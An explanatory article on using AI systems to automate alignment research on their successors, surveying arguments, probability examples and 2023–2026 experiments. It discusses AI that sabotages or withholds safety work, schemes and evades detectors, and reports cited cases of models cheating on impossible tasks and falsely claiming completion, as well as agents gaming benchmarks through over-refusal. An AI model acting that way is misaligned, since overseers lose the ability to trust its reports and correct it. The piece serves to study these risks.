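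The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets a higher bar. The AI must safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Reaching that bar wouldn't complete the handoff, because safety might still depend partly on human supervision. He suggests that the research could go ahead while people evaluate the results as they appear and step in only when they see a problem, which would put them on the loop.

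### Why not leave the research to people?

One reason to use AI for safety research is speed. Suppose a successor would normally take two years to build, and working out how to make it safe would also take two years. If AI makes the building ten times faster but people still do all the safety work, the successor is ready in about ten weeks, with a tenth of the safety work done. Carlsmith fears this kind of mismatch because human researchers are slow and scarce. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he concedes that the problem might need only a little human labour, but he doesn't want to rely on that. Leike complained in 2022 that his field had more promising projects than people to do them. Automation would let an organisation with money buy computing power and use it to do research.

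Proponents also think a human-level AI researcher would be easier to align than a superintelligence. Carlsmith points out that it should be no harder, so if people could align a superintelligence unaided, they could also align the researcher and then use its help. They might be able to align the researcher even if they couldn't align a superintelligence on their own. Using the researcher isn't always safer than aligning a superintelligence directly, though, because building it takes time and carries its own risks. Carlsmith also acknowledges that people dispute how much easier the researcher would be to align.

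The last reason is that checking may be easier than inventing. Leike finds it much easier to tell whether an alignment idea is promising than to think of one, and he asks what the best of a million ideas from a future model would look like. How much this helps depends on how accurate the checking is. Suppose one idea in 1,000 is good, and a reviewer accepts every good idea and wrongly accepts 1% of the bad ones. From 10,000 ideas, she accepts about 110, of which only ten are good. A second reviewer with the same error rate would reduce these to about eleven, ten of them good, but only if the two make independent mistakes. If both reviewers miss the same flaws, the second won't remove any of the bad ideas the first accepted.

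Leike adds that if people can't recognise a good proposal even with AI help, they will also struggle to agree on proposals from human researchers. Carlsmith sees a difference between the two cases. Someone reviewing a colleague's paper usually has good evidence that the colleague was trying to do honest work. With an AI, the reviewer may have much less evidence of this, so she has to rely more on the paper itself.

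People still have reason to do alignment research now instead of waiting. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a discussion of Leike's essay, thought that getting good research out of early AI systems was about as important as doing the research directly. People who have done a lot of alignment research may also be the best placed to automate it. Leike worried that a system close to his minimal product might speed up AI development more than alignment research, since the daily work in the two fields is so similar.

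### Proofs and persuasive arguments

Suppose an untrusted AI writes the software for a hospital drug pump, along with a proof that the pump never delivers more than 5 millilitres in any clock hour. A small checking program accepts the proof only if every line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The AI's eloquence and motives don't affect whether the proof is valid.

Suppose the AI writes a report arguing that its successor is safe because it refused every harmful request in 40,000 tests. No program can check that whole argument. People can rerun the tests, but they also have to judge whether the tests resemble real use, whether the successor could tell it was being tested, and what the report leaves out. An AI that writes convincing reports could influence all of these judgements.

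The pump could still harm a patient by delivering 5 millilitres at 9:59 and another 5 at 10:01. The patient would get 10 millilitres in two minutes, and the proof would still be valid. Changing "any clock hour" to "any period of sixty minutes" fixes this, but the new property doesn't cover the case where a nurse attaches a bag of double-strength medicine. The proof guarantees only the property that people wrote down, under the assumptions they made.

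This limits what proofs can do for alignment. People may be able to state precisely that a program never sends data outside a certain network, but nobody knows how to write "this system pursues what its users intend" as a formula. A commenter on *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?*, an essay about getting help from an untrusted AI, noted that choosing the right property is already among the hardest parts of software verification. He thought this choice would be especially difficult to delegate to an unfriendly AI, and that a capable AI might exploit a flaw in the checking program.

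People can partly check some AI outputs, less fully than a proof but more fully than a persuasive report. *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?* suggests asking the AI for a small, specialised program that answers a type of question, rather than for the answer itself. For example, people could test a physics simulator against existing measurements. They could also give the same task to separate systems and compare the results, or let an AI point to suspicious lines of code without letting it explain why.

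### Which research should come first?

Carlsmith would start by automating the research that people can check with experiments or formal proofs. Much alignment research resembles ordinary science, which people have long experience evaluating. For example, if an agent claims to have built a better monitor for sabotage, engineers can plant sabotage in some code and count how often the monitor finds it. This is harder than checking a leaderboard score, but the result doesn't depend on how well the agent argues.

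Conceptual research, as Carlsmith calls it, would come later. It includes questions such as whether good behaviour in a weak system is evidence about a much stronger one. To check answers to such questions, people can often do little more than think about the arguments, which Carlsmith considers a fairly weak form of checking.

Agents could start by running huge numbers of experiments on scalable oversight, ways to see what is happening inside a model, and ways to detect scheming, which would make later work easier to check. For instance, researchers might plant a hidden error in each of 200 arguments, test how well several kinds of AI-assisted review find the errors, and then use the best kind on new conceptual work. The test results would apply to that work only if the planted errors resembled the ones that agents really make.

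### Starting with an AI that has no goals

If the first agent must not scheme, developers could try to start with a system that has no goals to scheme for. In Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Karnofsky discusses several ways to limit an AI. The AI might care only about the next few hours, or know a lot about alignment but little about human psychology. Training an AI to write the code a particular person would write might also be safer than rewarding any code that achieves a goal. Karnofsky expected less limited systems to be more powerful eventually, so developers would have to keep to limited ones until they knew how to make the less limited ones safe.

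*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more detailed design called Scientist AI. One part generates theories that explain the data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The design also treats "someone wrote that the bridge is safe" and "the bridge is safe" as different statements. A model that only imitates text might repeat the claim, whereas Scientist AI would estimate whether it is true and why someone wrote it.

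The design has several features to keep goals from developing:

- Training uses a fixed set of data, and the system can't improve its score by changing anything in the world.
- It starts afresh with each question and keeps no memory of earlier ones.
- Users can ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer, which removes the advantage of a self-fulfilling prediction.
- It favours short theories. Each extra bit of description halves a theory's starting probability, so a hidden agenda that took ten bits to describe would make the theory 1,024 times less likely.

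For the despairing patient in Yudkowsky's example, a doctor could ask how likely he was to recover if nobody read the prediction.

Bengio and colleagues would use Scientist AI as a research tool and as a guardrail that blocks another system's action when the estimated chance of harm is too high. They would also use it to study whether and how anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent. They think it is particularly dangerous to give this last job to an untrusted agent, which might propose code with a back door that people can't find.

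If it works, Scientist AI could do research, judge and label without the hidden objective that makes those jobs risky. But it is still a research plan, and Bengio and colleagues call for further study of how goals might emerge despite the design. In the short term, they would adapt existing language models as guardrails. They would train the full version from scratch, because a model trained to imitate people might also have learned to pursue goals as people do.

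### What the companies plan

*Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* describes bootstrapping as central to the plans of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and to those of individual safety researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. Its author doubts that companies will spend their resources this way when the time comes. A former OpenAI team gave itself four years to solve alignment for superintelligence, according to a podcast interview with Leike (AXRP's *24*, 2023).

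In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it was plausibly within a couple of years of models that could automate much of AI research and development. In its view, if it relied on these models for alignment research, that research would be the first independent AI work that safety really depended on. It therefore wanted to study soon whether such models might sabotage safety work or hide their abilities.

In 2026 Anthropic described the plan as a possibility and reported early attempts at parts of it. In August it wrote that frontier companies "may eventually" let agents automate alignment research. It also reported a project in which agents looked for training methods to reduce deception, flattery and other common failures in a model. Anthropic could score those methods on safety benchmarks, so this is the kind of research Carlsmith would automate first.

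## What can go wrong if the weaker AI is unsafe or unreliable?

Every bootstrapping plan includes some version of the instruction "help us build a safe AI". Even an AI with no hidden aims has to decide what "safe" means before it can follow that instruction, and it may decide badly. A weaker AI may also sabotage the work, pass on its own faults to its successor, or convince people that a dangerous successor is safe because it mistakenly believes so itself.

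### What does "safe" mean?

The company with the servers could define a safe successor as one that never deletes customers' data, never acts without permission, or does what the engineers would want if they understood the situation. These standards sometimes conflict. For example, a system that waits for permission may lose customers' data while a disk is failing. The third standard also requires the system to guess what the engineers would want.

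If people let the weaker AI choose the standard, they still have to specify what they want, but indirectly. Instead of describing a good server system, they have to describe what makes an AI good at building one, or trust the weaker AI to work that out. This may help somewhat, because an AI that has learned from a vast amount of human writing can probably guess what people mean more accurately than anyone could state it in a short formula. An engineer could also ask it for fifty cases where two meanings of "safe" lead to different actions and settle those herself, but this would cover only the cases the AI had thought of.

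Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, use a narrower standard. Their overall safety assessment estimates only how likely the next system is to be scheming. This avoids many arguments about values, but a system that isn't scheming can still misread its instructions or cheat on a test. If the next system will also do alignment research, people must be able to judge that research well enough to assess the system after it, and watching the next system maintain servers won't show whether they can.

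Someone also has to turn the standard into a measure. People mostly choose the measures today, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to propose their own eventually. For example, an agent might measure honesty by how often a model admits mistakes. A model could then score well by admitting trivial mistakes and hiding serious ones, and every training method researchers selected with this measure would have the same flaw.

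### Four ways to fail

| Failure | What the weaker AI does | What people believe afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Deliberately spoils the work or holds back its best ideas | The successor is safe |
| Inherited flaw | Passes on its own faults without meaning to | The successor is at least as good as the weaker AI |
| No solution | Fails to find a way to make the successor safe, and reports this | They don't know how to make the successor safe |
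| Wrong assessment | Sincerely produces a convincing case that is false | The successor is safe |

These failures can overlap, since an inherited flaw may also cause a wrong assessment. They still need different remedies. A company can respond to sabotage by checking for hidden aims, but that wouldn't help with unintentional mistakes.

### Sabotage

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith points out that a scheming AI might hold back its best research. Reviewers can judge only the work they are given, so they may never learn that the AI had something better. The AI could also manipulate the reviewers or do other harm while it worked.

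Experiments limit what a saboteur can get away with. Carlsmith asks whether Einstein could have led physics astray on purpose. He could easily have withheld his best ideas, but it would have been harder to persuade other physicists of a false theory if they were watching for deception and could test the theory's predictions. A saboteur has more freedom in work that rests on argument alone.

Carlsmith sees three ways to go ahead despite the risk. The AIs that developers want to use may turn out not to scheme. Developers may be able to detect or prevent scheming. Developers could also use AIs that might be scheming, but only for work that people can check thoroughly and with other safeguards in place. He finds this last option frightening and would use it only until people could rule scheming out.

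Detecting that an AI is scheming doesn't tell people how to fix it. In the discussion below Joshua Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025), a commenter argued that training an AI against signs of scheming would probably just make it a better schemer. Clymer, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied that developers could train against one detection tool and use another to check whether the scheming had stopped. The commenter answered that developers mostly wouldn't know whether they had removed the behaviour or only the signal. Clymer's suggestion works best if the two tools rely on different kinds of evidence, so that hiding from one doesn't mean hiding from the other. Another commenter would stop using the AI and have earlier versions study it.

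### How a flaw could pass to the next system

In the same discussion, Yudkowsky asked how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI that can. He imagined a foundation that expects advanced AI in 2050 and wants to use an AI to find out whether that forecast is groundless. Whenever the foundation holds an essay contest about its own mistakes, its judges give the prize to an essay arguing that the danger is even smaller than they thought. An AI trained on these judgements will learn to write reassuring essays, possibly even if it has the knowledge to write better ones.

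Clymer suggested starting with an AI that faithfully simulates a top human expert working for three months. Several copies of it would build and check a simulation of the same expert working for six months, which would help build one for twelve months, and so on, with only a small change at each step. He accepted that errors might compound if nobody looked for them, but a faithful copy of a careful expert should look for them. The copies could also build a varied group of successors that tend to fail in different ways and can spot one another's faults.

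A critic replied that some work can't be split up like this, and that combining safe parts doesn't generally make a safe whole. Clymer agreed that the scheme was probably far from the best. He had meant it to show how safety could survive several handovers if the systems weren't badly misaligned to begin with.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a similar hope, called a "Basin of Good Deference". An AI is in this basin if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to make its successors more so. The first AI doesn't have to be perfect, because later ones correct its faults, much as a ball pushed up the side of a bowl rolls back down. Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like this exists but says it may be very hard to reach.

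Repair also takes time. Redwood Research thinks that keeping a system in the basin could take almost no effort, or ten times as much as making it more capable. If a capability improvement took one month and the matching safety work took ten, a company with a three-month lead would lose it before finishing the safety work.

### What ten handovers do to a small risk

Suppose each handover from one system to the next preserves alignment with probability 0.95. If the handovers are independent and nothing repairs a fault, the chance that alignment survives ten of them is:

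0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

For the overall chance of success to be 95%, each handover would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time. Smaller capability gaps help only if they reduce the risk enough to make up for the extra steps. Replacing each handover with two smaller ones helps if each of the two fails less than about 2.5% of the time.

Real handovers aren't independent, and this can make the result better or worse. The table changes one assumption at a time.

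| What happens over ten handovers | Chance that the last system is aligned |
|---|---|
| Each has an independent 95% chance of success, and nobody repairs faults | 60% |
| All use one method, which has a 95% chance of being sound and otherwise fails | 95% |
| Each has a 95% chance of preserving alignment and a 20% chance of restoring it if an earlier one lost it | 81% |
| The chance of success falls by one percentage point each time, from 95% to 86% | 37% |

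Handovers that share a method succeed or fail together. If the method is sound, ten uses are no riskier than one, but if it isn't, even a tenth recorded success is no evidence of safety. The chance of success may fall over time because later systems are harder to understand, or because small changes in their goals accumulate. Repairing faults raises the chance of success, but a system would repair only the faults it wanted to correct. A scheming system would try to preserve its hidden objective in its successor.

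### When the AI finds no solution

If the weaker AI can't make its successor safe and reports this, the company can at least stop. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* argued that if people learned early that alignment was insoluble, they would respond better, for instance by avoiding dangerous kinds of AI altogether. Carlsmith also values automated research partly because it could produce evidence of danger that persuades others to slow down.

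But a company that wants to continue may keep asking. If an AI wrongly claims success on 10% of attempts at an impossible task, and its mistakes are independent, it has an 88% chance of claiming success at least once in twenty attempts. The company then has to recognise that the claim is false, even though it was hoping for that answer.

Current AIs don't reliably admit failure, and an AI can cheat or misreport its work without scheming. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests from 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished a task in 29% of samples. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AIs that oversell their work and play down problems, mostly on large or difficult tasks.

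### How an honest AI could be convincingly wrong

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could lead people to trust a dangerous system even without sabotage or open failure. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, which have a clear standard of success, from fuzzy tasks, which have no such standard and may leave experts disagreeing about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those where human judgement is systematically wrong.

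Alignment research involves many judgement calls because nobody can safely measure what they most want to know. A developer can't put a powerful AI in a position to cause a disaster and see whether it does. Researchers have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the model, and weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave, and then judge what the results imply about the real system. Even a routine test involves choices about which behaviours to look for and how to interpret ambiguous ones.

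Scientists have often misjudged evidence. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether. They abandoned this theory after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. The mistake did little harm while it lasted, but an overconfident safety assessment might lead a company to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone found the error.

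This contrast is weaker for today's models. Researchers have found many faults in these models after release and fixed them in the next version, so trial and error still works to some extent. The argument applies fully once a single mistake could be irreversible.

People make errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why they may find an AI's errors harder to notice:

- Developers train AIs on human approval, which removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they don't.
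- AIs make unfamiliar mistakes. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for instance, and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this, and there may be subtler clues that a reviewer would never think to check.
- A solution for a very advanced system may depend on concepts that people can't follow.
- AIs produce much more research, so reviewers have less time for each paper.

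Training an agent on reviewers' approval could mislead the reviewers. In a hypothetical example, an agent's reports contain 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, so they catch 74 errors and miss 26. Training then removes errors in proportion to how often reviewers catch them, which leaves 8 obvious and 18 subtle errors in the next set of reports. At the same detection rates, reviewers now catch about 9 errors, down from 74, but still miss about 17.

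| | Errors in the reports | Reviewers catch | Reviewers miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 74 | 26 |
| After training | 26 | 9 | 17 |
| After training that also hides some errors | 44 | 11 | 33 |

After training, the reviewers see about an eighth as many errors as before but miss only a third fewer, so the reports are still better. In the last row, training turns a quarter of the obvious errors it would have removed into subtle ones, because reviewers approve of a report with a hidden error as much as one with the error corrected. The reviewers then miss more errors than they did before training. The danger of training on approval therefore depends on how often it hides errors instead of removing them, which Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate.

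### Ten tests with one flaw

An assessment can also be wrong even when every study behind it is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each offering some evidence that a successor isn't scheming. If all ten rely on the same wrong theory of how AIs behave, they may fail together.

Suppose engineers think a successor is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and give it ten tests. A safe system passes each test with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.45, so each pass doubles the odds that the system is safe. If the tests are independent, ten passes raise the odds to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, which is about 99.9% confidence.

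Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the tests share a flaw that lets unsafe systems pass as often as safe ones. For ten passes, the chance for an unsafe system divided by the chance for a safe one is:

0.9 × (0.45 ÷ 0.9)¹⁰ + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101

The odds of safety are then about 9.9 to 1, so confidence falls to about 91%. Engineers who overlooked the possible flaw would think the danger was about 1 in 1,000 when it was about 1 in 11.

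| Tests passed | Confidence if tests are independent | With a 1% chance of a shared flaw | With a 10% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.4% | 64.5% |
| 5 | 97.0% | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 98.9% | 90.8% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 99.0% | 90.9% |

Ninety more tests of the same kind would add almost no confidence, whereas passing one test that certainly doesn't share the flaw would raise it from 91% to about 95%. Engineers should therefore spend more effort looking for different kinds of evidence than repeating the tests they have.

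Nobody knows the chance of a shared flaw. Agents with the same training may have the same biases, and so may the people who review them. Bowkis and colleagues add that the connections can change suddenly. If a new system learns to influence its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't becomes doubtful at once. People could ask an agent to pick the few most important studies, which would be easier to combine, but then they would have to trust its choice.

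### Could training fix these errors?

Developers could train an agent on an easier task and hope the skill carries over. For example, an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent may learn the wrong thing. People also can't confirm that the skill carried over unless they can judge the new tests, which is what they needed help with.

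Scalable oversight might help by dividing a hard judgement into easier ones, but Bowkis and colleagues see two problems. First, some of the pieces will still need judgement, such as how far results from a small model apply to a large one. Second, current methods have no good way to recombine probabilities that depend on one another. In debate, the judge follows a chain of argument to a single weak point, but there may be no such point in ten sound studies that share an assumption.

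One proposal is to have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers to see which kinds of review find them. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes an earlier plan to give safety researchers faulty AI work without telling them. If they missed simple faults, nobody should expect them to find complex ones. Its author now thinks most of the plan wouldn't work as written, but still worries that early successes will make people complacent.

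### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith's reply builds on his proposal to automate experimental research first. He thinks people may not need much new conceptual research to build the first AI that does alignment research as well as a top expert. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives this reply some support. It reports that agents reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour that existing tests can measure.

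Combining the experiments into a safety assessment requires harder judgement. Carlsmith accepts that this is partly a matter of argument, but points out that the same is true in aviation and nuclear power. However, engineers in those industries can learn from earlier aircraft and reactors, while nobody has experience with AI systems more capable than people.

He also expects help from companies that want AI to do biology or design products, because they will have to solve many of the same problems of checking its work and have strong commercial reasons to try. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* was less hopeful. The commenter argued that developers can ultimately check progress in capabilities by results such as revenue, and can try again after a failure, but that for alignment they have only fallible human judgement and may get no second attempt.

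Alignment research done by humans can also go wrong. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that people argued for ten years about whether to believe him or Christiano without settling it. Yudkowsky meant that people who can't judge between two honest humans have little hope of judging an AI that may be lying. But his example also counts against leaving the research to people, who could act on a wrong answer even if no AI were involved.

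### Is it reckless to rely on an untried method?

Michael Dickens (2025), in *Alignment Bootstrapping Is Dangerous*, argues that one can reject bootstrapping without finding a specific flaw in it. Companies turn to it because they don't expect to solve alignment themselves, so they don't know how hard the problem is. They plan to solve it with a method nobody has used before, and failure could be catastrophic. Problems of unknown difficulty usually turn out harder than people expect, and new methods usually work less well. He compares the plan to building a moon rocket out of wood before anyone has invented metalworking, and citing the switch from maple to oak as progress.

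This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of success. It doesn't by itself show that another plan is safer, because nobody has aligned a superintelligence by human effort alone either. Carlsmith thinks it would be unwise to count on alignment being easy, advanced AI taking decades, or a long global pause.

Unlike the other plans, a pause that fails would leave people roughly where they started, perhaps with less time. If a company tries to align a superintelligence and fails, people may not be able to recover. Both men would welcome more time, and Carlsmith says that with enough of it, he would rely for as long as possible on the labour people trust most, probably human labour. They disagree mostly about what to do if they don't get more time.

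The strongest argument for going ahead with bootstrapping is that a less careful rival might do so anyway. Dickens takes this seriously, but he objects that companies rarely describe their plans that way. He thinks a global halt would become more likely if they called bootstrapping a dangerous last resort and asked for a halt. Redwood Research, which is not building frontier models, comes close to the statement he wants. It says that handing over to AI in a rush carries "huge risks" and that buying time would be highly preferable, but that a rushed handover is probably the best strategy if nobody can buy time.

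The two positions are partly compatible, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a careful company's plan has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe, a careless rival's has a 60% chance, and whoever builds the system first determines the result. If the careful company stops alone, the risk doubles to 60%. If it campaigns for a joint halt with a 20% chance of success, and goes ahead only if the campaign fails, the risk falls to 0.8 × 30% = 24%. So the rival gives the company a reason not to stop alone, but no reason to keep quiet about the danger, as long as the company can campaign without losing its lead.

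*Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment*, a companion essay by Dickens, makes the same distinction between one company slowing down and all of them slowing down together. He guesses that if companies carried out their bootstrapping plans as described, the chance of human extinction would still be above 50%. Redwood Research thinks that if the handover starts well, and only then, AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead. The two estimates don't directly contradict each other, because only Redwood Research's depends on that condition, and neither comes from a detailed calculation.

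### Is automated alignment a contradiction in terms?

Conitzer objects, more from logic than from track records, that building the automated researcher would be people's last alignment work. If they took no further part, the system would either be aligned with humanity or not. He doubts they could do this last work well when they don't know what kinds of future to plan for. He thinks an automated process would be better than nothing, but calls relying on it a "Hail Mary", a long, desperate pass in American football.

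Conitzer allows one possible exception. If the system could faithfully simulate people, consulting the simulations would be a way of getting more human input. Clymer's simulated expert would qualify if the simulation were faithful enough. But Conitzer points out that an imperfect simulation relies on a model of people that the AI has learned, and an AI that developers had tried to align would probably contain such a model anyway.

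The last piece of human work may still be easier than the whole job. For example, the owners of a new hospital could hire a director and let her hire everyone else. Choosing her would be their last staffing decision, and they could make it well without knowing how to choose a surgeon. But they would still have to know what makes a good director, and a bad one could fill the hospital with people like herself. Similarly, the first AI in a chain might repair its faults or pass them on to later AIs.

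Carlsmith avoids the supposed contradiction by keeping people as evaluators, and thinks they might still contribute to safety even when AI is well beyond human ability. Conitzer also wants some help from AI, so the two disagree less about the principle than about whether people could keep up. Conitzer expects the process to become too fast, and the judgements too difficult, for people to stay involved. He notes that in the last two years leading models have failed in new ways that he isn't sure anyone clearly predicted.

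### The assumptions behind the disagreement

The two sides differ over how dangerous the first AI researcher would be. A post on Anthropic's alignment blog assumes that if an early, broadly capable AI were misaligned enough to do irreversible harm, some known technique could probably reveal this in time. Karnofsky's *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* records an opposing view. Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that training an AI to do important scientific research would be dangerous in itself. Carlsmith reports his argument that good researchers have to keep asking what they are trying to achieve, and that an AI that asks this may change its aims. If Soares is right, building the first AI researcher is about as dangerous as the later steps of the plan.

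They also disagree about whether an AI's good work on tasks people can check is evidence that it will do well on tasks they can't. Clymer would trust an AI to reason about questions whose answers people can't judge if it changes its mind in response to new evidence as reasonably as the best human thinkers do and isn't badly misaligned. His critics see no reason to expect that skill to carry over to those questions. People could test this by having non-experts alone supervise an AI on problems that only experts can judge.

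Finally, they differ over whether safety research can keep pace with capabilities. Dickens expects companies to put most of their human-level AIs to work on capabilities, much as they do with their human staff. One reader replied that devoting even 5% of a company's resources to safety might be enough, because the AIs doing safety research would also improve, and that a shortage of computing power might slow capabilities research more than safety research. Dickens agreed that 5% might be enough but thought it probably wouldn't be, and noted that some safety experiments also need a lot of computing power.

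## What have experiments shown about AI supervising or improving AI?

Researchers have used weak models to train strong ones, asked agents to fix other models' faults, and measured how often a stronger system fools a weaker judge, but nobody can yet test a whole chain of handovers.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a small model as a stand-in for people supervising a system more capable than themselves. They trained the small model on a task and had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong. They then trained a much larger model on those labels alone. To find out how well the larger model could have done, they trained another copy of it on correct labels.

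They summed up the outcome in one number:

performance gap recovered = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) ÷ (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

Suppose a weak model diagnoses 60% of server faults correctly. A strong model trained on its labels gets 72%, and one trained on correct labels gets 80%. The share of the gap recovered is (72 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.6. A score of 0 means the strong model trained on weak labels did no better than the weak model, and a score of 1 means it did as well as the one trained on correct labels.

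A student model can outperform its teacher because it has already learned a lot about the task in earlier training, and the teacher's labels mostly show it which task to do. If the teacher's errors follow no simple pattern, the correct rule may also be easier to learn than those errors.

When GPT-4 was trained on language tasks using answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, it closed nearly 80% of the gap between that model's performance and its own when trained on correct answers. This required an extra training term that let GPT-4 keep its own answer when it was confident. With plain training, it closed only about 10% of the gap when predicting which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. The second result is more worrying for bootstrapping, because developers use such predictions to train their assistants.

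GPT-4 may simply have been bad at imitating GPT-2's errors. Burns and colleagues warned that a future model, trained on vast amounts of human writing, might imitate human errors much more easily. The researchers also needed the correct answers to calculate the score, so people supervising a system on questions they can't answer couldn't calculate it. Even a high score is an average, so a student that recovered 97% of the gap might still have learned to approve repairs that delete logs.

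### Agents that look for a better method

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic project from April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to Claude agents, which proposed ideas and ran experiments to recover more of the gap. The models in these experiments were small, with a Qwen model of half a billion parameters teaching one of four billion.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods from earlier work and reached a score of 0.23. After five more days, AI agents reached 0.97. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000.

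The agents worked for 800 hours, about seven times as long as the two people, who put in 112 hours if they worked eight-hour days. This may not matter to an organisation that can buy 800 hours of research for $18,000, but it makes the result better evidence of fast, cheap searching than of good judgement. The score also comes from one chat dataset, and small models may not behave like large ones.

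The agents were also looking for ways to supervise without correct answers, but after each experiment they received a score based on correct answers, so they could tell whether they were making progress. Researchers could use the resulting method where no correct answers exist, but they would have to assume that it still worked there.

In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that the only meaningful human role in the project was proposing research directions. He thought the real question was when machines could do that well too.

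### Ten failures with a score

In August 2026 Chen and colleagues reported giving agents a broader job, which was to train bad behaviour out of a model. They chose ten failures that researchers already knew how to test for:

- flattery, in which the model gives in to a user's false belief
- deception
- hallucination
- concealing uncertainty
- reward hacking
- power seeking
- social bias
- privacy violations
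- jailbreaks, in which the model complies with a harmful request in disguise
- prompt injection, in which it obeys instructions planted in the material it is reading

Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Another Claude model checked the code against that paper and the rules. The agent then had about 30 minutes on one processor to train a small open model, and a separate program scored the outcome. The agents could read one another's results.

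For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

gap closed = (trained model − untrained model) ÷ (perfect score − untrained model)

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of three to five of these scores, so a method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored zero, even though its ordinary average was one-third.

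For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly held in simulated conversations where another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour. But the gains varied in size, with the best method closing 82% of the gap for deception and only 26% for flattery.

Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but their test of instruction following was too small to detect drops below roughly 11 to 13 points. Scores on that test fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and every drop passed the check. One such loss might be acceptable in return for a safer model, but losses could add up over several generations of bootstrapping.

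### Did the agents beat the researchers?

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and each researcher had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

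The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 scored methods per failure. The highest of 150 scores is also partly luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the top one would typically score about 8 points too high. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities, so the agents had little to beat there. Chen and colleagues see the results as support for dividing the work, with people choosing the benchmarks, agents searching for methods, and people refining what the agents find. They don't treat the results as a direct comparison.

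In a second comparison, both groups had the same chance to revise. The agents started from a human idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that agents may not need an expert to pick a method once someone has defined the problem and how to score it. The result doesn't answer Clark's question, because people had chosen which ten problems were worth solving. The agents without a human idea had also read plenty of human research.

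The agents produced many methods, but many were similar. For flattery, 98% of the methods used one basic approach. Chen and colleagues gave each of five agents working on jailbreaks a different human idea, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. Hundreds of such studies could easily share a flaw, in which case an assessment based on all of them would be little more reliable than one based on a few.

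Chen, Wen and Kirchner published the study on Anthropic's alignment blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's current title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. The narrower title fits the evidence better because the experiments cover only failures with an existing test. Chen and colleagues say the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

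### When a high score means little

In a separate test on prompt injection, the agents had only one benchmark to improve. Their best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2% of the gap on one and made results 12% worse on the other.

Three larger teams then worked on jailbreaks, each with a different benchmark. Together they proposed 1,188 methods, and every team improved its score on its own benchmark. On average, the winning methods made almost no difference to scores on benchmarks the teams hadn't seen. Some methods raised the score by making the model refuse nearly everything. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests, though a separate check rejected such methods.

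Using several benchmarks helped, but perhaps only up to a point. For deception, Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different places in the ranking. On a scale where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4, and the top-ranked method 5.7. The difference between the last two is well within the margin of error. Moving from the middle of the ranking to the top may therefore have added no safety that the audit could detect, although four methods are too few to be sure.

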